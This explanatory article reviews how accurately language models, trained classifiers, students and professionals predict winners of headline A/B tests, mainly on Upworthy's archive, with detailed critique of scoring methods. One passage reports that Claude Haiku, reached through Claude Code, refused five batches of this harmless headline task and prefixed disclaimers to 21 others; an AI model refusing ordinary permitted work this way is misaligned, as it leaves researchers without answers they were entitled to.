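# How accurately language models pick winning headlines, compared with editors and trained predictors

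## Headline tests and how a prediction is scored

A headline test is a randomized experiment in which a publisher shows different headlines for the same story to different readers and counts the clicks. Once enough readers have seen them, the publisher shows everyone else the headline that did best. The New York Times has an in-house platform for these tests. Upworthy, a US site that owed much of its growth to them, ran more than 30,000 tests of headlines and images between 2013 and 2015.

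Until a headline test ends, many readers see one of the weaker headlines, and a news story can be out of date within a day or two. Predicting the winner from the wording alone would help, so researchers have studied whether language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next) can do it. Reported accuracy ranges from little better than a coin toss to nearly nine times in ten. This variation is partly due to differences between the models, but a good part of it is due to how the predictions are scored.

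### One test on New York's water

*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024), a study of headline prediction on Upworthy's data, reports the counts from one small test. The test compared three headlines for the same story about gas fracking and New York's water supply.

| Headline | Clicks | Impressions | CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply | 15 | 2,675 | 0.56% |
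| How YOU Can Help New York Stay Un-Fracked In Under 5 Minutes | 19 | 2,639 | 0.72% |
| Why Yoko Ono Is The Only Thing Standing Between New York And Catastrophic Gas Fracking | 34 | 2,734 | 1.24% |

An impression is one showing of a headline, and the click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions. The Yoko Ono headline is the observed winner, with a measured CTR more than double that of the water-supply headline. But 34 clicks is not many, so the headline with the highest measured CTR may not have the highest true CTR.

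A significance test puts a number on that doubt. For two headlines with click rates r₁ and r₂ and impressions n₁ and n₂, the usual version divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √( r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here r is the click rate of the two headlines pooled. If z lies beyond ±1.96, the pair counts as significant at p < 0.05, meaning that two equally good headlines would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. For Yoko Ono against the water supply, the gap is 0.68 percentage points, the standard error is 0.26 and z is about 2.65. In their July 2024 draft, Ye and colleagues use a closely related test and report p-values of 0.009 for that pair, 0.054 for Yoko Ono against the runner-up (the "Un-Fracked" headline) and 0.496 for the two losers against each other. Only the first difference is significant, though the second is close.

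### The Upworthy Research Archive

Most of what is known about predicting headline tests comes from one publisher, Upworthy. J. Nathan Matias, Kevin Munger, Marianne Aubin Le Quere and Charles Ebersole described the Upworthy Research Archive in the journal *Scientific Data* in 2021. The archive holds 32,487 tests from January 24, 2013 to April 30, 2015, with 150,817 "packages" (Upworthy's word for a headline, an image or a combination of the two) and about 538 million impressions. Editors picked the packages they thought most promising, and the testing system showed each with equal probability. Readers saw the headline, sometimes with an image, but not the article, so the article's content could not affect whether they clicked. The median package received 3,117 impressions. Upworthy did not calculate in advance how much traffic a test would need.

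Ye and colleagues dropped the image tests because the images can't be recovered from the archive. That left 17,681 headline tests with 77,245 headlines, an average of 4.37 per test; half of the tests had exactly four. Readers clicked 3.7 million times in 277 million impressions, for an average CTR of 1.35% and an average of fewer than 50 clicks per headline.

Researchers do not all use the same part of the Upworthy Research Archive. Its *About the archive* page describes an exploratory release of 4,873 tests and a confirmatory release of 22,743, both random samples drawn week by week. The remaining tests, nearly 4,900, are presumably in the "holdout" file listed with the exploratory and confirmatory files among the inputs in DDDOH's *LLM_News*, the code repository for *LOLA*.

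In 2024 Matias and his co-authors published a correction reporting that randomization was out of balance for part of the period the archive covers. When that happens, the readers of one headline may differ from the readers of another, so a gap in CTR may reflect the readers rather than the wording. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, followed the correction and discarded every test created from June 25, 2013 through January 10, 2014, about six and a half of the archive's 27 months.

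Ye and colleagues describe no such exclusion. The only filter they report removes image tests, and their count of 17,681 tests is the same in the 2024 drafts and the 2025 journal abstract, so tests from the faulty months are probably in both their training and test data. This should affect the absolute level of any score more than comparisons between methods, since the same flawed labels apply to every method.

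### Four ways to get a prediction

Prompting means asking a language model which headline will win without training it on headline tests. The prompt may include no solved examples (zero-shot) or a few (few-shot). A persona panel is a set of prompts that each describe a different reader, and the researcher combines the simulated readers' answers into one prediction. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and an embedding classifier is a simple statistical model that learns from past tests which embeddings go with clicks. Fine-tuning adjusts the language model itself on the results of past tests, mostly by LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Ye and colleagues trained 1.7 million weights this way in a model of 7.5 billion.

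### Pair accuracy and top-1 hit rate

Two scores are most common in the literature. Pair accuracy is the share of headline pairs in which a method picks the headline with the higher observed click-through rate, and random guessing gets 50%. The top-1 hit rate is the share of tests in which the method's first choice is the observed winner. Random guessing is right half the time in a test with two headlines and a quarter of the time with four, so its expected hit rate over a collection of tests is the average of one divided by the number of headlines in each test.

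One method can look excellent on pairs and mediocre on whole tests. Take an invented test with 3,000 impressions per headline:

| Headline | Clicks | CTR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 1.6% |
| B | 45 | 1.5% |
| C | 27 | 0.9% |
| D | 24 | 0.8% |

Four of the six possible pairs are significant, because A and B each beat C and D by a significant margin. The differences between A and B and between C and D are not significant. Suppose a method that separates strong headlines from weak ones, but not strong ones from each other, is applied to five tests like this. In four of them it ranks A and B above C and D, ranking A first twice and B first twice. In the fifth it wrongly ranks C first, followed by A, B and D.

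The method orders 18 of the 20 significant pairs correctly, a pair accuracy of 90%. Its first choice is the observed winner in two of the five tests, a top-1 hit rate of 40%. If the scorer keeps only the most clearly separated pair from each test, A against D, the same five rankings score 100%.

Real results follow the same pattern. Jung and An's fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters score between 83% and 87% on pairs and between 43% and 47% on whole tests from the same period. Ye and colleagues switched from scoring pairs to scoring whole tests between versions of *LOLA*. The abstract of the July 2024 draft gives 82–84% for the trained models, measured on pairs. The abstract of the version published in *Marketing Science* calls models of the same kinds only "marginally" more accurate than random predictions. Because the scoring changed, the second abstract doesn't show a failure to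 reproduce the first.

### Why significant pairs are easier

Pair accuracy in these papers nearly always means accuracy on pairs whose click-through rates differ significantly. Ye and colleagues found that 39,158 of the 140,655 pairs in the headline tests, or 28%, were significant at the 0.05 level. This threshold keeps only pairs with large gaps, so a method scored on them is never tested on near-ties. With about 3,100 impressions per headline and an average click-through rate around 1.35%, two headlines have to differ by nearly 0.6 percentage points, more than 40% of the average rate, before z reaches 1.96.

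Even among significant pairs, models are more accurate when the gap in click rate is larger. When Jung and An sorted their pairs into thirds by this gap, a small fine-tuned model scored 80% on the narrowest third and 87% on the widest, and a prompted model improved by ten points. Their selection method also tends to pick easier pairs, because it takes only the pair with the smallest p-value from each test, whereas Ye and colleagues used every significant pair. Pair accuracies from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, though chance level is 50% in both.

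Ye and colleagues make a reasonable case for the filter. They argue that choosing the wrong headline does the publisher little harm when the two perform about equally well, and that any common set of pairs is enough to rank methods. The second point seems right, but the first is only partly true.

A test with 3,100 impressions per headline will usually miss a true gap of 0.3 percentage points, even though a gap of that size means a fifth more clicks. An editor choosing among four drafts also can't know which pairs will turn out significant. In a third of Jung and An's test experiments (1,413 of 4,305), no pair met their conditions. The top-1 hit rate includes those tests, so it is closer to the editor's situation, but it also counts a method as wrong for missing a winner that may have been decided by chance.

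### The two main test sets

Zikun Ye and Hema Yoganarasimhan are at the University of Washington, and Yufeng Zheng is at the University of Toronto. *Marketing Science*, a peer-reviewed journal, published their paper in 2025, but their pair accuracies come from the July 2024 draft, a working paper that was not peer-reviewed. Jiwoo Jung and Daecheol An both list Sigmine as their affiliation, and their paper is a preprint that no journal or conference has reviewed. They did commit their evaluation rules and main comparisons to a file before the corresponding runs, and they mark which analyses they added later.

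| | Ye and colleagues | Jung and An |
|---|---|---|
| Split | random, by test | by date, at October 1, 2014 |
| Faulty months | no exclusion described | excluded |
| Training data | 12,376 tests | 7,537 headline sets; 4,928 pairs |
| Whole tests scored | 3,263 | 4,407 headline sets from 4,305 tests |
| Pairs scored | significant pairs (July 2024 draft only) | 2,892 significant pairs, one per test |
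| Top-1 chance | 33.02% | 25.1% |

Jung and An use "headline set" to mean a group of headlines that ran on the same article with the same image and lead paragraph, so that only the headline varies. They ran most of the commercial language models on a random 600 of the 2,892 pairs to save money, and they did not score those models on whole tests. In the July 2024 draft, Ye and colleagues also tried their prompts on a sample of 1,000 significant pairs, and they held back a random fifth of the tests to judge the trained models.

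A split by date is closer to a publisher's situation, since a publisher learns from past tests and predicts future ones. With a random split, the training data include tests from the same weeks as the test data. In this archive, the choice of split seems to make little difference. When Ye and colleagues re-split their data by date, the top-1 hit rate of their embedding model changed by less than a tenth of a point.

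### Where the 33% comes from

The two chance levels in the table should be nearly equal, because both come from the same archive. Ye and colleagues count 1,619 tests with two headlines, 939 with three, 8,836 with four, 2,964 with five, 2,685 with six and 638 with seven or more. Averaging the chance of a correct guess (one divided by the number of headlines) across those tests gives about 25%, in line with Jung and An's 25.1%. Yet Ye and colleagues list random guessing at 33.02%, and they do not explain the figure in the November 2024 version of their paper.

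A table of running costs in its appendix lists 12,039 headlines in the test set. Over 3,263 tests, that is an average of 3.7 headlines per test, compared with 4.37 in the full data. The tests in this set therefore seem to include fewer headlines than the ones Upworthy ran.

The most likely cause is a precaution against leakage. Upworthy sometimes ran a headline again under a new test number, so the same headline could appear in both the training and the test data. The November version mentions deleting whole tests for this reason, but that cannot account for the shortfall. A fifth of 17,681 tests is about 3,536, with some 15,450 headlines. Getting from there to 3,263 tests and 12,039 headlines would mean deleting 273 tests averaging more than twelve headlines each, and fewer than 4% of tests had seven or more. The July draft describes a different rule, under which Ye and colleagues discarded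 only the repeated headlines. A four-headline test that loses two headlines this way becomes a two-headline test, where a random guess is right half the time. If they kept that rule, it would account for both the smaller tests and the higher chance level. In some tests, the "winner" would then be only the best of the remaining headlines. This is an inference from the counts that Ye and colleagues do not confirm.

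Their results on other splits support the same conclusion. The embedding model scored five to six points lower on five other random splits than on the main one. Ye and colleagues suggest that the main split happened to put easily distinguishable headlines into the test set, but with more than 3,000 tests, chance should move the score by only about a point.

The top-1 hit rates in the two papers can't be compared directly because their chance levels differ. A score of 47% is 14 points above chance on Ye and colleagues' test set but 22 points above on Jung and An's.

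## How well editors and readers guess the winner

Upworthy's editors let readers' clicks decide the winner, but they wrote far more headlines than they tested. In a 2012 slide deck, described in Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (2023), the company told them to write 25 headlines for every piece of content. The company expected the 24th to be terrible and the 25th to be "a gift from the headline gods", because desperation would push editors past the obvious ones.

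Only about four headlines per story reached a test, so an editor who followed the rule would have discarded about 20 drafts each time. Even so, tests accounted for 22.9% of all impressions on the site, by Ye and colleagues' count.

A model that predicts Upworthy's winners is therefore choosing among headlines that an editor already liked, which is probably harder than choosing among raw drafts. An editor who could reject hopeless drafts but not rank the promising ones would be very useful to a publisher, yet would score no better than chance on the archive's tests, because the hopeless drafts aren't in them. No reader saw the discarded drafts, so the archive can't show how well editors or models choose which drafts to test.

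### Two surveys of students

The most direct measures of how well people pick Upworthy's winning headlines come from two surveys in the appendix of *LOLA*. Ye and colleagues randomly drew 3,000 pairs of headlines with a significant difference between them and showed them to undergraduates at a large public university, 20 pairs per student. One survey ran for a week in April, and the other ran from the end of April to mid-May.

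| | April survey | May survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 202 | 339 |
| Pairs in the pool | 3,000 significant, 500 not significant | the same 3,000 significant pairs |
| "Equally good" as an answer | yes | no |
| Attention checks | none mentioned | two |
| Answers received | 3,809 | 4,571 |
| Correct on significant pairs (chance 50%) | 45.22% | 51.58% |
| Correct, students who read news every day | 42.35% | 47.48% |

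Ye and colleagues report that neither overall figure differs significantly from 50%, and conclude that people have a limited ability to tell which headlines are catchier. Frequent news readers did no better than the rest, though the April survey included only about a dozen daily readers and the May survey 28. In a footnote, they argue that managers can't predict the better version either, but they surveyed no managers or editors.

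The wording of the question is a problem for this conclusion. The researchers told the students that there were "no right or wrong answers" and that they only wanted their opinions. For each pair, the students picked the headline they found more attractive, not the one they thought had drawn more clicks from Upworthy's readers, a different group who came mostly from social media in 2013–2015. A student who found a headline tacky but knew it would get clicks would have followed the instructions and still given an answer counted as wrong. Wording also affected the three language models that Jung and An tested with both questions. All three were less accurate when asked to answer as a reader.

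The surveys also provide little evidence of how well readers would guess as a group. The pool had at least 3,000 pairs and each survey collected fewer than 5,000 answers, so a typical pair got one or two answers, too few for a majority vote. A group can predict well even when each member is only slightly better than chance, as long as the members make different mistakes.

### Is 45% the same as guessing?

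The claim that both figures are indistinguishable from 50% seems wrong, because the students' 45.22% in the April survey is probably too low to be explained by guessing. If they were guessing, the standard error of their score would be √(0.25/n), where n is the number of answers scored. Ye and colleagues don't report n for this survey. They report 3,809 answers in total, but before calculating accuracy they dropped every "equally good" reply and the insignificant pairs, which should be about a seventh of the answers. If students called a fifth of the remaining pairs equally good, about 2,600 answers were scored. The standard error would then be just under one percentage point, and the score would be almost five standard errors below 50%. It would be compatible with guessing at the 0.05 level only if n were about 420 or less.

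This check treats all 2,600 answers as independent, but the 202 students each answered many pairs. If some students are much better than others at picking winners, the real uncertainty is larger. For a score of 45% to be consistent with chance, though, the students' individual accuracies would need a standard deviation of about 33 percentage points, with some students right nearly always and others almost never.

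The May score is about 2.1 standard errors above 50% by the same check, just over the usual threshold for statistical significance. Modest differences between students would be enough to put it below that threshold, so "no better than guessing" is a fair description of that survey.

It is unclear why the April students did worse than chance. They may have disliked the kind of headline that gets clicks, as Jung and An say readers in general may dislike click-bait and still click it. But the May survey used the same significant pairs and apparently the same kind of students, who scored slightly above 50%. The differences in design don't explain the April result either, because inattentive or undecided students answer more or less at random, which moves a score towards 50% but not past it. The shuffled headlines may have been matched to the wrong click rates, but that is a guess, and the November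 2024 version of the paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy. The May survey's 51.58% is the safer number because that survey had attention checks and no answers to discard.

### What journalists prefer

Editors might do better than students because they have spent years watching which stories people read, but that experience can also change their taste. *Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) scored headlines for simplicity, using measures such as common words and readability, and compared the scores with clicks in 7,371 tests at *The Washington Post* and 22,664 at Upworthy. Simpler headlines drew slightly more clicks at both.

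They then surveyed 524 people recruited online. Each participant read ten headlines and picked the one they would select if reading the news. Some of the headlines came in either a simple or a complex version. Participants picked one of these headlines 69% of the time when shown the simple versions and 44% of the time when shown the complex ones. In a memory task afterwards, they were also better at recognising phrases from the simple headlines.

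Professional writers, including journalists, who took the same survey didn't favour the simple headlines or read them more carefully. Shulman and colleagues infer that people who produce news may not be well suited to presenting it to a general audience.

That may be true, but the journalists, like the students, were answering for themselves. A journalist can enjoy a dense headline and still know that most readers will skip it. Even an editor with no feel for simplicity would pick winners almost as well as one who had it. Within tests, the correlation between the gap in simplicity and the gap in click rate was 0.055 at the *Post* and 0.022 at Upworthy. Squaring these correlations shows that simplicity accounts for 0.3% of the variation at the *Post* and 0.05% at Upworthy.

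### Professionals asked to forecast

The closest thing to a proper forecasting test of professionals used web pages rather than headlines. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) recruited 15 people with at least two years' experience running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a page. They guessed the winners of 50 real tests from screenshots, and every test had a statistically significant winner. They skipped any test they recognised, which left 740 answers.

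The 15 practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. Their high-confidence answers were right 49.3% of the time, and a majority vote of all 15 was right in 24 of the 50 tests. Yet they agreed with one another far more than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.53 between pairs. Dooskin calculates that the 15 were statistically equivalent to fewer than two independent experts. They apparently shared a theory of what makes a good page that did not predict the results.

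Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells AI predictions of such tests and benefits if people appear to predict them poorly, although he labels the result exploratory and also publishes the product's failures. With only 50 tests, the 95% interval on the practitioners' accuracy runs from roughly 38% to 59%, so the study could have missed a modest skill.

The choice of tests matters even more. Dooskin balanced the set so that the original page had won 25 tests and the redesign 25. In the larger catalogue that he used to score his own product, the original won only 30 of the 152 significant tests. Somebody presumably expected each redesign to win, so professional judgement had already failed once in half of the 50 tests. A practitioner who always sided with the redesign would score 50% on the balanced set and about 80% on the full one. The 80% isn't meaningful either, because a catalogue of case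 studies over-represents successful redesigns. Neither mix of tests therefore shows how often a professional would be right about an ordinary test.

Dooskin also relays an older result from Ron Kohavi, co-author of a textbook on online experiments. Kohavi asked more than 200 practitioners to predict the results of eight real A/B tests and offered a prize for six correct answers. Nobody won, and the average was 2.3. Dooskin calls this chance but doesn't say how many answers each question allowed. There were probably three, such as A, B or no difference, because guessing would then average 2.7 correct. With only two, it would average four, far above the practitioners' score.

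Researchers who study headlines have also guessed wrong. Claire Robertson and colleagues, whose analysis of 22,743 Upworthy tests Nieman Lab covered, expected words of anger, fear and sadness all to raise clicks. Sad words did, fearful words lowered them, and angry words had no detectable effect. The researchers were predicting averages over thousands of headlines, which should be easier than predicting the winner of a single test. The effects were also tiny. A one-standard-deviation increase in sad words raised the odds of a click by 0.7%, so even someone with a correct theory would rarely have picked the winner.

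### ChatGPT at a Dutch broadcaster

Some newsroom trials test how well language models write headlines rather than how well they predict winners. Omroep Brabant, a Dutch regional broadcaster, and the editorial analytics company smartocto tested ChatGPT's headlines against the broadcaster's own. ChatGPT's headline won 23 of the 40 tests, and the original won the other 17.

In this test, ChatGPT wrote headlines but didn't predict which would win, and the results also reflect an editor's work. ChatGPT offered three alternatives per article, and an editor chose one and often rewrote it, because some suggestions were wrong, too sensational or out of keeping with the broadcaster's style. For example, the original headline about a major house fire in Breda reported flames shooting from a roof. None of ChatGPT's suggestions was usable, but one mentioned that two houses had been evacuated. The editor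 added that detail to the original headline, and the new version got a CTR of 11.35%, compared with 8.46% for the original.

For the first 20 articles, the prompt contained only the article's web address. The free version of ChatGPT used in the trial couldn't open web pages, so it had to work from the words in the address. With so little information, 23 out of 40 is respectable, but it is weak evidence of an advantage, because a fair coin would come up heads at least 23 times in 40 about one time in five.

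Smartocto also compared the gains in clicks, which were 9.2% for ChatGPT's headlines and 19.3% for human editors' headlines, and concluded that editors do better to write their own alternatives. But the 19.3% is the average gap between the original headline and the winning headline in a separate set of nearly 9,000 articles on 57 news sites. The two figures come from different publishers and articles, and possibly from tests with different numbers of alternatives, so they don't show who writes better headlines.

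The 19.3% is indirect evidence of how well editors choose headlines. Smartocto assumes that the original is the headline editors would have published without a test. If so, their choices got noticeably fewer clicks than the best headline available. Some of that gap is luck, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. At about 50 clicks per headline, Upworthy's average, the most-clicked of four equally good headlines would beat the original by around 15% through chance alone. The effect would be smaller with more clicks per headline, but smartocto doesn't report how many its tests had.

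### Editors and models on the same tests

A limited search found no study in which editors and current language models predict the same headline tests. Jung and An report that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 72.1% on significant pairs, but their main results include no human score. Dooskin tested both humans and a model on material from the same kind of catalogue, but reports their results on different selections of tests. His model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.11 against the real outcomes of significant tests, compared with −0.03 for the practitioners, and both intervals include zero.

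The evidence that models now beat editors at this task is therefore indirect. The best models probably predict Upworthy's clicks better than an undergraduate's personal taste does. But an experienced editor asked what the audience will click might score well above the students, and the available data don't rule that out.

The missing study would be cheap to run. Thirty editors could each guess which headline got more clicks in 20 of the pairs that the models have already judged. With 600 answers, the standard error of the editors' average accuracy would be about two percentage points, or somewhat more if they differ a lot in skill. That would be small enough to distinguish an editor score of 60% from the model's 72%.

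## Language models asked to pick the winner

The model scored 72% with prompting alone, which a publisher could try in an afternoon. Results from prompting were poor in 2024 and much better by late 2026, but a single model's score can still vary by several points depending on the order of the headlines, the wording of the question or the software that delivers it.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2024

Ye and colleagues asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and the larger GPT-4, to pick the catchiest headline in each of their 3,263 held-out tests. The prompt defined "catchy" and described the model as a marketing expert who specialised in choosing headlines. Language models sometimes favour the first option or a particular label, so the researchers shuffled the headlines and tried letters, numbers and symbols as labels. They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero.

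In their July 2024 draft, Ye and colleagues had run a similar experiment on 1,000 significant pairs with a shorter prompt, which asked an "editor" to choose the catchier of two drafts. Both experiments included few-shot versions, with two or five solved examples in the prompt. In some of these versions, the researchers deliberately gave wrong answers to the examples.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5, top-1 (chance 33.02%) | GPT-4, top-1 (chance 33.02%) | GPT-3.5, pairs (chance 50%) | GPT-4, pairs (chance 50%) |
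|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.76% | 37.85% | 54.20% | 57.26% |
| Two, right answers | 34.23% | 39.96% | 48.70% | 63.60% |
| Two, wrong answers | 31.60% | 38.77% | 50.85% | 62.90% |
| Five, right answers | 30.95% | 39.17% | 51.30% | 60.80% |
| Five, wrong answers | 30.59% | 38.28% | 50.10% | 61.80% |

With no examples, GPT-4 picked the observed winner about five percentage points more often than random guessing would. GPT-4o, a newer model, did no better.

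GPT-3.5 without examples scored three points below chance on whole tests. With 3,263 tests, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap. GPT-3.5 may have preferred the sort of headline that lost, but it scored 54.2% on pairs, which is evidence against this. Some of its replies may also have been unusable and counted as wrong, but Ye and colleagues don't say how many they had to discard.

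They list cost among their reasons for rejecting prompts as a replacement for experiments. The main problem is accuracy, and the cost objection seems weak because the GPT-4 run with two examples cost $15.87 for all 3,263 tests, or about half a cent per story.

### Why wrong examples did no harm

Examples raised GPT-4's accuracy on pairs by four to six percentage points, and those with wrong answers helped about as much as those with right ones. The experiment on pairs is more informative because a wrong answer there is the exact reverse of the right one. If GPT-4 had been learning from the examples what Upworthy's readers click, reversed answers should have made it pick the losing headlines more often. It still scored 62.9% and 61.8%, above the 57.26% it scored with no examples.

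The examples therefore seem to have helped by making the task clearer. Ye and colleagues interpret their result this way too. The examples show what an Upworthy headline looks like, how close the alternatives are and what form the answer should take, and a reversed example shows all of this equally well. Sewon Min and colleagues found the same pattern on other language tasks in 2022.

That reading is probably right, but the experiment was a weak test of whether a model can learn from past results. Ye and colleagues drew a few examples at random and used the same ones in every prompt. Knowing that one headline about a murder trial beat another is little help in picking the winner for a story on fracking. They also tried using more examples, which didn't improve the results significantly, but they didn't choose examples to suit the story.

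### Claude Opus 5.5 in late 2026

Jung and An asked Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial model made by Anthropic, a more direct question. They told the model that it was an expert in online media and that Upworthy had tested different headlines for the same story, with the same image, on Facebook users in 2014–2015. They then asked which headline in each pair got the higher click-through rate. Each request contained ten numbered pairs, with the two headlines in random order, and the model had to answer with one line per pair and no explanation. They set the temperature to 0.7, so a second run could produce different answers.

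Opus picked the headline with the higher observed CTR in 72.1% of the 2,892 significant pairs (95% interval, 70.5% to 73.8%), far above chance but slightly below an embedding classifier's accuracy. Opus's monthly accuracy stayed between 69.7% and 74.4% from October 2014 to April 2015.

Opus's 72% is 15 points higher than GPT-4's 57% from two years earlier, and the change of model probably explains some of that gap, since Opus scored 67.3% even on the third of pairs with the narrowest gaps in click rate. But Jung and An scored Opus on an easier selection of pairs. They also asked about clicks, while the 2024 prompt asked which headline was catchier and did not mention Upworthy or its readers. Nobody has scored Opus on whole tests, so there is no current figure to compare with GPT-4's 37.85%.

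Jung and An also tested whether more computation would make Opus more accurate. They set it to high reasoning effort, so that it worked through each choice before answering, asked it five times per pair with the headlines in a fresh random order each time, and took the majority answer. This scored 73.7% on the 600-pair subset, 3.5 points higher than the 70.2% from a single quick answer on the same pairs. That difference is near the limit of what 600 pairs can detect. Because the reasoning effort and the number of votes changed together, it is also unclear which of them helped.

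### Ten similar pairs as examples

Jung and An's experiment with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, comes closer to a fair test of learning from examples. For each test pair, they included in the prompt the ten most similar of the 4,928 training pairs, each with its actual winner.

They measured similarity between pairs of headlines by how the wording differed within each pair, rather than comparing individual headlines. Subtracting one headline's embedding from the other's gives a direction that represents this difference, and the search finds past pairs whose differences lie along the same line. The order of the two headlines doesn't affect the search, since each example is labeled with its winner.

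With these examples, Sonnet scored 71.2% on the 2,892 pairs, compared with 62.8% without any. Jung and An report a gain of 8.5 points, with an interval from 6.4 to 10.5.

The true gain from examples may be much smaller. Jung and An also asked Sonnet about 2,292 of the same pairs in both orders, again without examples, and its average accuracy was 68.0%. Measured from that figure, the examples add about three points. The two sets of pairs differ only by the random subset of 600, so the choice of pairs can't explain the five-point gap between the two accuracies without examples. The gap probably comes from the instructions or the software used to reach the model.

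The instructions also changed partway through the run with examples. For 603 pairs, Sonnet received a long default set of instructions along with the researchers' own, as it had in the run without examples. For the other 2,289, it received only the researchers' instructions. Accuracy was 69.5% on the 603 pairs and 71.7% on the rest.

It is also unclear whether it mattered which headlines were marked as winners in the examples. Jung and An report no version with the answers reversed, so the examples could have helped Sonnet by clarifying the task, as they apparently did for GPT-4. Past pairs with a similar contrast ought to be more informative than random ones, but even the closest example was usually only loosely similar to the test pair. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.33, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

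### One model, several scores

A model that judged only the wording would choose the same headline in either order. Jung and An tested this by showing the 2,292 pairs in both orders to Sonnet, to the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, and to a compressed version of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Sonnet chose the same headline both times in 72% of the pairs.

The researcher then has to decide whether a pair on which the model gives contradictory answers earns half a point, counts as an error or is excluded.

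| Model and question | Same choice in both orders | Accuracy, half a point for a switch | Accuracy, switch counts as wrong | Accuracy, switches dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, which got the higher CTR | 72.0% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Sonnet 5.5, which would you click | 72.7% | 65.5% | 51.9% | 71.3% |
| Haiku 5.5, which got the higher CTR | 66.8% | 61.4% | 44.9% | 67.1% |
| Haiku 5.5, which would you click | 56.3% | 51.1% | 30.1% | 51.9% |
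| Qwen3-8B, which got the higher CTR | 53.4% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, which would you click | 26.7% | 51.8% | 15.1% | 56.6% |
| Two coin flips per pair | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Sonnet's accuracy on the CTR question is 54%, 68% or 75%, depending on how the same answers are scored. The 54% counts only pairs that Sonnet got right in both orders. Chance under that rule is 25%, because someone who flipped a coin for each order would be right both times in a quarter of the pairs. The 75% overstates Sonnet's performance because it leaves out more than a quarter of the decisions an editor would need.

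It is still worthwhile for a publisher to ask the model about each pair in both orders, since this roughly doubles a very small bill and flags the pairs on which the model's choice depends on position. Jung and An did not report this check for Opus. Its 72.1% comes from one run with one random order per pair, and the interval around it accounts for the choice of pairs but not for variation between runs.

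The wording of the question also affects accuracy. Asking which headline the model would click, instead of which got the higher CTR, lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for Sonnet, 4.7 for Qwen and 10.3 for Haiku, which ended up barely above chance. Jung and An argue that a model asked to answer as a reader reproduces what people say they like, which differs from what they click. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, which is that the CTR question names the measure the researchers will score.

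Haiku's accuracy also varied with how it was accessed. Jung and An sent it the same 600 pairs through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to the model, and through Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line program for software developers. Haiku scored 60.3% through OpenRouter and 53.2% through Claude Code. Claude Code adds its own long instructions and doesn't let the user set the temperature. Haiku declined to answer five of the 60 batches sent through Claude Code, leaving 50 pairs unanswered, and began its responses to another 21 batches with a disclaimer.

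Under their main rule, Jung and An count a missing answer as wrong. When they instead counted missing answers as votes for the second headline, the gap between the routes shrank from 7.2 points to 4.3, so refusals explain a good part of it. A drawback of putting ten pairs in one request is that a single refusal loses ten answers.

In their other experiments, on short videos and news clicks, Sonnet's two routes mostly had similar accuracy but gave the same answer only 64% to 79% of the time. Some of that disagreement would appear between any two runs, because the command-line answers involve random sampling. A single answer about one story is weak evidence for an editor, even if the model is right 70% of the time on average.

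### How the models treat question marks

Accuracy shows how often a model is wrong but not what misleads it. Jung and An therefore compared seven visible features of the headlines with the clicks and with each model's choices. For the question mark, the comparison works as follows:

1. Give a pair +1 if only headline A has a question mark, −1 if only headline B has one, and 0 if both or neither do.
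2. Calculate the correlation between this number and the actual winner across the 2,892 pairs. A negative correlation means that question headlines tend to lose.
3. Replace the actual winner with the model's choice and calculate the correlation again.
4. Compare the two correlations. If the model weighs question marks as readers' clicks do, they should be about equal.

The two prompted models in the table are Opus, asked about CTR, and the base version of Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click. A base model has been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. Jung and An measured Qwen's preference from the probabilities it assigned to "A" and "B", averaged over both orders of the headlines to remove any constant preference for one position.

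| Feature | Actual clicks | Base 8B model | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question mark | −0.174 | +0.075 | −0.072 |
| First-person word (I, me, my) | +0.109 | +0.048 | +0.064 |
| Digit | +0.111 | +0.070 | +0.121 |
| Length in words | +0.118 | +0.151 | +0.171 |

A question mark appears in 725 of the 2,892 pairs. Assuming that nearly all of those pairs have it in only one headline, a correlation of −0.174 means that the headline without it won about 67% of the time. By the same calculation, Opus chose the headline without the question mark about 57% of the time and the base 8B model about 43%.

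Random mistakes can't explain why the base model favoured questions when they tended to get fewer clicks. Such mistakes would pull a clearly negative correlation towards zero, not make it clearly positive. The wording of the prompt doesn't explain the preference either. When Jung and An asked the same model which headline got the higher CTR, its overall accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.0%, but its correlation with question marks stayed positive at +0.101. After fine-tuning on past tests, the same model, asked the original question, had a correlation of −0.165, close to that of the clicks.

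The result for Opus is harder to interpret. Its correlation has the right sign but less than half the right size, and some shrinkage is inevitable in a model that is wrong 28% of the time. If a predictor is right with probability a and its errors have nothing to do with the feature, its expected correlation is

(2a − 1) × the actual correlation

With a = 0.721, that is 0.442 × (−0.174), or −0.077. Opus's −0.072 is almost exactly what its overall accuracy implies.

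In their main test, which sets a tougher standard, Jung and An added random errors to the embedding classifier trained on clicks until it was only as accurate as Opus. The degraded classifier still avoided question headlines more strongly than Opus did, by 0.072 (interval 0.034 to 0.112). The test is exploratory because they devised it after seeing the correlations.

The two calculations disagree because trained classifiers rely on visible cues more heavily than the formula assumes. Opus also relies heavily on digits and length, but not on question marks. It seems to miss that cue, which it could have learned from past tests, but it does not favor headlines that are questions.

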